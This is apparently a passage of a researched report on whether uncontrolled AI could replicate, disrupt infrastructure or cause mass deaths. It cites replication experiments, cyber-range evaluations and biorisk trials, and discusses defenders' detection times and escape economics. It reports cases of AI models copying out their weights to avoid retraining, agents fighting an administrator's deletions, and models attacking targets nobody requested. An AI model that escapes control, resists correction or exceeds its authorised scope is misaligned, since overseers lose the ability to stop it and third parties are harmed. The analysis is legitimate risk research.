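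Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such judgements should guide policy. A car insurer can count past accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but there is neither a record of AI catastrophes nor a precise model of them, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend measures that help whatever the probability is, such as better security and early warning. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on those measures, and a small budget only makes sense if the risk is small or the measures don't work well.

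The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. It compares the risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 appeared to have a 2% chance of hitting the earth until better measurements settled the question. The 5% in the example could be of this kind. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the catastrophe is impossible and a 50% chance that it has a 10% probability each year. The average is 5%, but ten years without a catastrophe would cut the chance that the danger is real from 50% to about 26%, and the estimated yearly risk from 5% to about 2.6%. If the 5% were instead a known, constant rate, like that of a well-studied natural hazard, ten years without a catastrophe would not change the estimate.

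## Could an AI keep running and copy itself after escaping?

The size of a rare disaster depends partly on how long the AI system behind it keeps running, and a developer may be unable to switch off a copy on somebody else's machines. Fraud losses add up for as long as an agent stays active. Engineers can repair a power network after an attack, but not if an agent keeps breaking what they fix. Work on a weapon or a long campaign of deception might take months, and the system would have to keep running throughout. A lasting loss of control also requires the system to keep running.

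To keep going without its developer, an AI system needs four things:

- a model, either its own copy or access to someone else's;
- computers to run on;
- income to pay for those computers, unless it steals the use of them;
- the ability to outlast people's efforts to remove it.

### Weights or instructions

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. An agent that copies its weights to a new machine no longer depends on its developer. But the files are large, and AI companies guard the weights of their best models.

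An agent could also spread by copying only its instructions and memory, which is much easier than stealing weights. The essay *Personality self-replicators* points out that a small set of text files defines an agent such as OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted its user's emails. A free program runs the agent and sends each request to a language model elsewhere. The essay describes such agents as unlikely to threaten human existence but predicts harm like that of computer viruses. It warns that the threat could escalate quickly if the agents that spread best multiply.

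These agents are vulnerable because they need someone else's model. In the discussion of *Personality self-replicators*, its author expects early versions to rely on leading commercial models, whose providers could refuse to serve them. As freely available models improve, the agents could run those instead, and it would matter less whether they copy their instructions or a model's weights.

### Palisade's replication experiment

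In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the AI-safety group Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into another computer and set up a working model there. In earlier experiments, agents had access to the target from the start. The team put an agent on one machine and a website with a security flaw on another. A single prompt told the agent to break in and copy a model across, and nobody helped it after that. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

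The Qwen models in the test could copy themselves because they are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay on company servers, so agents using those models copied the largest Qwen model in the test instead.

| Model running the agent | Model copied | Success, leaving out runs in which the agent refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
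| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Some models often refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it copied itself in only 7% of all runs. A test of capability can reasonably leave out refusals, since an agent that had decided to copy itself would not refuse to do so.

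The 81% figure for Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence about escape than it seems, because the agent installed another company's model, and the copy would have had that model's abilities and habits. The lower figures for the Qwen models are better evidence of self-replication.

Copies could also make further copies. Starting from machines that an agent had already taken over, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of attempts at a second target and 6% at a third. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Palisade had set up all four machines and stopped the run there.

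Low success rates do not necessarily prevent spread, because a copy can try again:

new copies made by each copy = attempts before removal × chance of success per attempt

The number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. If each attempt has a 6% chance of succeeding, that takes about 17 attempts per copy. Replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy might make that many attempts within a day if it could find enough suitable targets.

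The experiment made it easy to find and enter a target. The prompt told the agent where the target was, and each website had a single, simple flaw, no defences such as intrusion detection, and login details that real sites rarely expose. The target also needed powerful graphics processors (GPUs) and, for the largest Qwen model, space for about 119 gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding such servers that are weakly defended and reachable over the internet, but they did not test this.

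Air and colleagues see further barriers when no human launches the process. A criminal can download an open-weight model and tell it to spread, but a leading company's model acting on its own would first have to get its weights out of the company or recreate them, then find enough hardware, which might need to be specialised. They expect these barriers to fall as smaller models improve.

The system would also need some reason to copy itself. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that 11 of 32 models tested by Xudong Pan's team at Fudan University copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", so a person had supplied the motive. Air and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its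 weights in 35% to 80% of simulated trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Models can therefore try to copy themselves without a direct order, but so far this has depended on unusual circumstances that researchers created.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses RepliBench, a set of 20 groups of tasks, to test the separate skills a model needs to replicate. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto new computers, and keeping it there. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and another is to buy computing time from a cloud provider.

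AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and worst at copying themselves and keeping access.

AISI cautions that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", because the test tasks are simplified and a model in the real world would have to complete several steps in a row unnoticed. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, and the risk of detection would lower that further. AISI also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

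The institute's figures cover models released up to October 2025. Palisade's results from spring 2026 suggest that models have since become better at copying themselves, at least on machines with weak defences. There is still little evidence about whether a copy could stay on a machine while its owner tried to remove it.

Companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

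### What it costs to run a copy

Air and colleagues give rental prices of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, the Nvidia processors that run many large models, and $1 to $2 for one older A100. The table assumes that each copy runs all year, that the price per processor stays the same for larger orders, and that a large model needs eight H100s. At the lowest price, one copy of the large model costs

8 processors × $2.50 an hour × 8,760 hours = $175,200 a year

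| Hardware for one copy | One copy for a year | 1,000 copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| One A100 (enough for Qwen3.6-27B) | $8,760 to $17,520 | $8.8 million to $17.5 million |
| Two H100s (enough for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | $43,800 to $70,080 | $44 million to $70 million |
| Eight H100s (assumed for a larger model) | $175,200 to $280,320 | $175 million to $280 million |

Some models need even more. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, takes up over a terabyte, while eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

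Criminals make enough money to pay such bills. At the lower price, running 1,000 copies of the large model would cost about 1% a year of what Americans reported losing to fraud in 2025, and the proceeds of the Bybit theft would cover more than eight years. But an AI system would have more trouble handling the money than a gang would, and a company renting out 8,000 H100s is likely to ask who the customer is.

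A copy that stole only enough to keep running would do little harm. By the same figures, a copy that paid its rent entirely by theft would have to steal at least $480 a day. A thousand such copies would steal about $175 million a year, or 0.035% of GovAI's estimate for all cybercrime. Matching that estimate would take nearly 2.9 million copies, running on 23 million H100s. Far fewer copies could do as much harm only if each did far more damage than it needed to support itself.

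### Running on stolen household devices

An escaped AI could avoid renting computers by taking over other people's. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be only months away from spreading between cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. They project that small models will match GLM-5.2's abilities by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

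GLM-5.2 completed a simplified version of the process on eight emulated Android devices that required no login. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that it reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each of them. No other open-weight model in the test completed the process without GLM-5.2's help, and the models small enough to fit on the devices could not do it reliably.

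Cheap devices are also very slow. Anthropic's team linked 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a single 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. At that speed, writing a million tokens takes about a month.

Even a large network of hijacked devices would give an escaped AI little computing power. According to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, Anthropic estimated that a network the size of Kimwolf, an existing botnet of such devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model. Together, the copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, which a criminal could rent for $0.9 million to $1.4 million a year at the prices above. The hijacked network's advantage would be that nobody could switch it off at a single point.

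Small models can partly make up for their limits by passing on what they learn. When a nine-billion-parameter model passed its notes to the next generation, the success rate for getting a model to run on a new device rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. In this case, it helped to copy the instructions and memory along with the weights.

Security specialists disagreed about the study's importance. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found it technically interesting but somewhat exaggerated, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*. He said that running a model on cheap televisions was not in itself a major threat. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the scenario was possible and worth studying, but that its probability was unknown. Ji's view fits the evidence better than alarm or dismissal, because the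 projection rests on a trend in small models that could easily be off by a few months either way.

### Who would stop it?

A company that rents out computers can check customers' identities, trace payments and close accounts. It can also look for large file transfers, unusual processor use and machines searching the network for targets. But Air and colleagues note that AI businesses move large models around every day, so these signs alone are not enough to identify a rogue copy. Companies also tend to be slow to notice intruders. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days, and a system that needs an hour per copy could spread a long way in that time.

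Household devices allow slower spread but get less attention. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. Suppose it doubles every *T* days without interference, and defenders remove half of any group of copies within *H* days. The actual doubling time is then

1 ÷ (1/*T* − 1/*H*)

If *T* is 4 and *H* is 10, the number of copies doubles every 6.7 days, and one copy becomes about 131,000 in 113 days. If defenders can reduce *H* to 3, the copies die out. The model is crude because it ignores that vulnerable devices run out and that investigators who find one copy can usually recognise others. It still shows that slow replication gives defenders a real chance if somebody is looking for the copies, but owners of TV boxes often aren't. Volný cites a report by the security journalist Brian Krebs that criminals were already relaying internet traffic through millions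 of these boxes without the owners' knowledge.

Those criminals would compete with an AI system because they use the same insecure devices and lose income if it slows a device down or prompts the owner to unplug it. A gang might remove the AI from devices it wants to keep. It might also steal cryptocurrency from an AI agent, as the attacker who tricked Bankr did. Rivals could slow an AI's growth and reduce its income, but they would have no reason to remove it from devices they do not want.

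The argument that developers can protect their weights is weaker, because open-weight models don't have to be stolen. SecureWorld's *Alert* contrasts GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, with Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company or a regulator can switch off. SecureWorld adds that people can run GLM-5.2 on consumer-grade hardware, though this seems doubtful given the model's size. AISI estimated that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

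Open models make a self-sustaining AI more likely but reduce the additional harm from one that acts without permission, because criminals can launch the same model themselves. The first AI system to keep running for long on stolen machines may well be one that a criminal released and then could not stop, in which case it would start as misuse and become uncontrolled AI.

### Cases outside the laboratory

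Nobody has publicly confirmed that an AI system has copied itself and kept running outside an experiment. Anthropic said in October 2026 that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

In the nearest known case, AI agents tried to preserve notes rather than copy models. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* describes how automated accounts began filling DSE Wiki, a nearly abandoned German website, in May 2026. By mid-June, agents were leaving answers there for other agents that faced the same test questions. When the site's administrator started deleting the pages, the agents looked for ways to keep them online. For five days, the administrator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. The agents also replaced the front page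 with their own links, and the administrator restored it nine times.

Independent researchers traced the accounts to what they believe were internal OpenAI experiments. About half the accounts had names that seemed to refer to the company, but OpenAI has not confirmed that the agents were its own. If they were, OpenAI could have stopped the flood by switching them off, but the notes would have stayed on the wiki, where later agents could find them.

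## Could an uncontrolled AI disable infrastructure or large parts of the internet?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known prediction of disruption on a scale that criminals have never reached. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) imagines a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He fears that, 6 to 12 months after he wrote, such a swarm could take over the whole internet through a "persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

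He published the essay in September 2026, so he means the period from March to September 2027. He warns about what a swarm could do, but doesn't claim that one will do it. He also accepts that the July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security specialists complained that he gave few details of how a takeover would happen.

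### What a takeover would require

A botnet is a network of devices hijacked by malicious software and controlled remotely. The owners usually keep using their devices without noticing. Schneier explains that criminals rent out botnets for sending spam, guessing passwords or flooding a website with so much traffic that real visitors can't reach it.

Botnets are already very large. Mirai, which spread in 2016, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that together had infected more than 3 million devices. Jacobs's *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* describes a botnet of Android TV devices that grew from 74,000 in 2023 to over 10 million in 2025. Its operators used it mainly to fake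 clicks on advertisements.

None of these botnets took over the internet. If ten billion devices are online, a botnet of 10 million has one in a thousand of them, and most are cameras and TV boxes that nobody else depends on. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that people should ask what "take over" means in practice. It could mean controlling most devices, cutting most people off, or keeping a foothold that nobody can remove. For the damage Amodei describes, at least four things would have to be true:

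1. The agents can break into many kinds of system, including some with good defences.
2. They do so although nobody has asked them to.
3. They keep their access while people try to remove them.
4. The resulting outages are wide and long enough to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

A simple formula shows how much the cost depends on repair:

damage = output lost per day × days until service returns

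The world produces goods and services worth roughly $300 billion a day. To cost $200 billion, an outage would have to stop a tenth of this production for about a week, or a hundredth for more than two months. This estimate leaves out permanent losses such as destroyed data, which would raise the cost, and work that companies make up later, which would lower it. NotPetya, the most expensive attack of the past decade, cost about $10 billion, a twentieth as much as such an outage.

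### Skill in simulated attacks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack instead of a single step. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and, according to NIST, has about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Another range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system, and its attack takes seven steps.

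Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate range in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The later results in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

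| Model | Corporate network completed | Industrial control system completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | No |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three successes to six may be partly luck. A low rate can still be dangerous if failed attempts have no consequences, because five independent attempts at 30% each give an 83% chance of at least one success.

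On a real network, a failed attempt often alerts the defenders. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the tests don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but it can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

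A test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, suggests that AI models are still limited in evading detection. Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments in Anthropic's incidents, gave the model short tasks that tested separate skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evading detection, Astra scored 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%, and it never succeeded against fully hardened targets. For a botnet to survive for months, evading detection matters at least as much as breaking in.

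Models that anyone can download are weaker still. In NIST's tests of exploit writing, the open-weight model Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on a target in 41 attempts, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average. A swarm running beyond any developer's reach would need either an open-weight model or stolen weights, so the results for the best closed models overstate what such a swarm could do today.

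The gap between today's agents and Amodei's swarm might close quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If task length kept doubling every 4.7 months, an agent that can do 20 hours of an expert's work could do about 48 hours of it after six months and about 117 hours, or three working weeks, after twelve.

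That would be enough for a serious attack on one organisation, but attacking thousands of different networks would take far more. A swarm could divide the work, as the agents in July did, though more agents would also give defenders more to notice.

### Attacks that nobody requested

The ranges show what models can do when instructed. In September 2026, AISI published a finding about what GPT-6 Astra does without instructions, from a test of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that many other organisations install. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* identifies the targets as people who maintain open-source software.

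The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off for the tests. The attacks were simulated, so they harmed nobody.

This is some of the best evidence of propensity, because no one had asked for the attacks. But the rates count only completed attacks, so they reflect both willingness and skill. The same gap would appear if both models tried equally often and Astra succeeded more often. Under either explanation, more unrequested attacks succeed with the newer model, and victims are affected by that increase whatever its cause.

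OpenAI says in its published safety assessment that the same model, Astra, is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It cites a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent. Both findings could be right, because a model may behave better on ordinary programming work and worse on a hacking task with its safeguards off. An average over everyday tasks would barely reflect the worse behaviour.

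Models have also behaved this way outside simulations. In its own tests, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

A supply-chain attack can disrupt many organisations at once by compromising a supplier they share. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Airlines cancelled 5,000 flights that day and some emergency phone lines stopped working, according to *The global tech outage showed how we’re just one mistake away* (Morrow, 2024).

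### From a break-in to a long outage

Power companies, waterworks and factories run their machinery with control systems, known as operational technology, that are separate from their office networks. These systems open valves and switch circuits on and off. An intruder with full control of the office network can read email and delete files, but to cause a blackout it has to get into the control system, understand the equipment at that particular site and give it harmful commands. It also has to get past protective devices that shut machines down before they break.

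A long blackout is harder to cause than a short one. If an attacker only switches equipment off, staff can often switch it back on by hand. To keep the power off for weeks, the attacker must destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, or keep undoing the repairs.

When Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower simulation in April, it got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the machinery. Its three successes in May show that a model can complete an attack on a simulated control system, but not how long a real plant would stay shut. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, told CBS News that they might cut off one region's internet connections by hacking a power station or by using an employee's login to shut it down. Nobody has shown an agent doing this to a real power station.

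Cyberattacks can also stop physical work without damaging any machines. Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars in 2025 because its computer systems were down. Attackers may therefore be able to halt a business without touching its operational technology. The distinction between disrupting business computers and disrupting operational technology matters most for electricity and water, where a long failure would endanger people as well as profits.

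Repair is slow when people have to do it machine by machine. Many devices in the CrowdStrike outage needed an administrator to restart them and delete a file by hand. If that took 15 minutes per device, fixing all 8.5 million would take about 2.1 million hours, or a week's work for 53,000 people. That outage was an accident, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update and told everyone how to fix it. An attacker could prepare several such failures, time them for the worst moment and target the repair tools as well. To make the damage last, an agent would have to keep its access during the cleanup, and the replication experiments have not tested whether it could.

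### The argument about military agents

The weakest part of most disaster scenarios is the AI's motive. Agents have attacked other systems to cheat on tests or finish tasks, and shutting down a power network would rarely help with either. Dubber and Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that governments will build agents to disable infrastructure, so the system would not need to develop a destructive aim on its own.

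Dubber and Lazar's argument has three parts, the first of which is technical. Lockheed Martin's "Cyber Kill Chain" divides an attack into seven stages, from gathering information to carrying out the mission. Dubber and Lazar give examples of AI tools that can already handle each of the first six with little or no help. They call the last stage the weakest link, because it requires a system to decide reliably what to do inside a messy, unfamiliar network. In their example, an agent told only to disrupt another country's election has to work out which records matter and when losing them would do the most harm.

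States may also have political reasons to build AI agents that can attack infrastructure. They already threaten each other's electricity, fuel and water systems because the threat is useful. A small country without nuclear weapons might want a system that automatically strikes back if an enemy destroys its government or cuts it off from the internet. Such a system would deter an enemy only if it could act without human approval. Dubber and Lazar expect these pressures to push states into fielding agents before fully testing them.

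If its makers lost control of it, an AI agent built to attack infrastructure could continue after they wanted it to stop, or spread to countries they never meant to attack. Unlike a rogue tank, it wouldn't run out of fuel or ammunition, and it could copy itself. Unintended spread is realistic even without AI, since nearly all of the damage from NotPetya fell outside Ukraine, the country it targeted.

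This account explains motive better than most, and it partly meets the test of additional harm. Damage to the intended target is ordinary cyberwar, so only damage that the government did not order, or could no longer stop, counts as harm from uncontrolled AI. The technical part is less convincing, because tools that each handle one stage do not automatically work together. AISI's later results partly answer that objection, because Mythos Preview linked 32 steps in a row, though on a small and undefended network. There was also no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

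*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that independent agents appeal to attackers because frequent messages to and from headquarters can give an operation away. But an agent running on hijacked devices may have too little memory and processing power for a capable model, while the defenders can run better models on better machines nearby. A government can avoid this problem by moving the agent to its own large servers, but it can then stop the agent by switching them off.

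### Reasons to doubt a collapse

Many computer scientists consider a takeover of the whole internet close to impossible. Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet is a network of networks. Millions of routers from different manufacturers run different operating systems, so a flaw in one kind leaves the others working. The internet's designers also built it to survive the loss of any part, and that protection applies whether the attacker is a person or an AI model.

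This argument applies better to the cables and routers than to the services that people use. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that a disaster "doesn't have to be the whole internet". The Week's *Blackouts* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 60% of the cloud-computing market. In November 2025 a fault at one company, Cloudflare, knocked out services as different as ChatGPT and the New Jersey transit authority's app.

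Computing power is another limit. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs models and processors. The supplier of a commercial model can cut off the swarm's access, and with an open model somebody has to pay for the computing. Lee calls this a leash that defenders have never had on a botnet. Hijacked TV boxes have very little computing power, which supports his point. But a swarm would not need to run a model on every device it controlled, because a few thousand agents on powerful servers could direct millions of devices.

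AI also helps defenders. *AI and Cyber*, an early 2025 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, quoted an official of the US Army's Cyber Command as saying that AI was starting to shift the advantage from attackers to defenders. Since then, models have found software flaws faster than people ever did. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 monthly update, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. But customers' machines stay vulnerable until somebody installs the fixes, and hospitals and power companies often can't do that quickly.

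Johansmeyer argues mainly from history. Two RAND analysts announced in 1993 that "cyberwar is coming", and the fear persisted for decades although the evidence never justified it. He thinks warnings about AI follow the same path and distract from dangers that are already real. The warning in Schneier (2016), *Someone Is Learning How to Take Down the Internet*, fits this pattern. It reported that somebody, perhaps China or Russia, was carefully probing the companies that run the internet's basic services. Soon afterwards a botnet attacked one such company, Dyn, but Schneier thought angry hackers were probably responsible, and the internet recovered.

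This record is a good reason to distrust dates and dollar figures, including Amodei's. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because past attackers were people with something to lose. Johansmeyer also objects that warnings about AI rely on words like "could" and "may", but anyone describing an unprecedented event has to use such words, whether or not the event is likely. The evidence so far makes a takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 look very unlikely. An expensive outage that begins with one widely used supplier is much more plausible, because accidents have already caused several.

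### The outages of November 2026

If an AI agent caused a large outage, people might not know it for some time. They might also blame AI for outages it had nothing to do with, as many did in November 2026. A Microsoft failure that began on 12 November cut hundreds of millions of users off from their email. On 13 November, a communications fault led the Federal Aviation Administration to halt departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had failures on 16 November, as did Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency on 17 November.

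Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry blamed the outages on "SI", short for superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Mullin also said he was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. In a fuller quotation in Comic Sands' *Homeland Security Secretary Ripped After Offering Up Bizarre AI Theory*, the contact's theory is that AI now writes and repairs code faster than older systems can cope with, which suggests that Mullin didn't mean a rogue agent.

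The known causes of these outages are more ordinary. IBTimes UK links the FAA failure to a router installation and the JPMorgan Chase failure to a software bug. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and that the company said AI agents were not involved. Apple blamed an internal update, and the National Security Agency's network failed during scheduled maintenance.

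AI may still have contributed indirectly to the outages. Entrepreneur, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, attributes them to a surge in fixes for software flaws that AI tools had found. If each fix is as likely as before to break something, eight times as many fixes will cause eight times as many failures. This is plausible in general but unproven for the individual outages. Microsoft hasn't said what its network fix was for, and installing a router is not the same as patching a flaw. Even if the explanation is right, the harm came from people rushing repairs, not from an AI system acting without permission.

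Some experts doubted that the failures were a coincidence. In Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, calls so many random failures at once "statistically improbable" and suspects a shared cause. Whether they were improbable depends on how common such failures are. If they happen independently at an average of one a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is about 0.06%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 3%. At an average of two a week, the yearly chance rises to about 58%. The count also depends on news coverage, because trouble signing in to Marriott's website would hardly have made national news in a quieter week.

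Herbert Lin of Stanford University told the same newspaper that a common agent behind the failures was very unlikely, but that he couldn't rule it out. Investigators need time to rule out such a cause. When Cloudflare failed in 2025, its chief executive first suspected an attack, but the cause was a file that had unexpectedly doubled in size. OpenAI announced that its agents were involved in the July intrusion five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to dates given by IBTimes UK. Until the cause is clear, operators have to choose between restoring service at once, which is right after a faulty update, and isolating their systems first, which is safer if an intruder is still inside.

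## Could an uncontrolled AI cause mass deaths?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This is the personal opinion of somebody close to the technology and isn't based on any measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the fears into two broad categories: people could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or lose control of it.

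Discussions often merge two questions that need separate answers, whether AI helps someone who wants to kill and whether an AI could cause deaths with no such person behind it. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) is about runaway agents, but in all its examples of bioterrorism a person asks a chatbot for help. Nearly all the evidence concerns misuse, partly because misuse is easier to study. Researchers can give people a chatbot and see what they manage to do.

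An uncontrolled AI could also kill without a weapon by disrupting hospitals, as ransomware has done on a small scale. Killing thousands or millions of people would probably require a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or the failure of a system such as a national power supply.

### How much does AI help people?

Successful biological attacks are very rare. David Manheim, who runs a research association on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources for it. Amodei fears that AI will provide the missing skill to otherwise average people who already want to do harm.

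Models do well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about fixing failed experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices with a language model scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%. The novices apparently made little use of what the models could do. An AI working alone would not have that problem, but it would have nobody to do the laboratory work.

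The best evidence about real laboratory work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them the leading models of the time, without the filters that block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the rest of the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants used a harmless virus in tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks.

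Four people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a beginner's chances by about three-quarters, multiplied them by 2.6, or had any effect in between. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

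Some other results suggest modest help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The share of people reaching each intermediate stage was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

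One explanation for why the models didn't help more is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits that explanation. But SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The cause matters for the future because better models can fix wrong advice much more easily than they can give a beginner practical skill.

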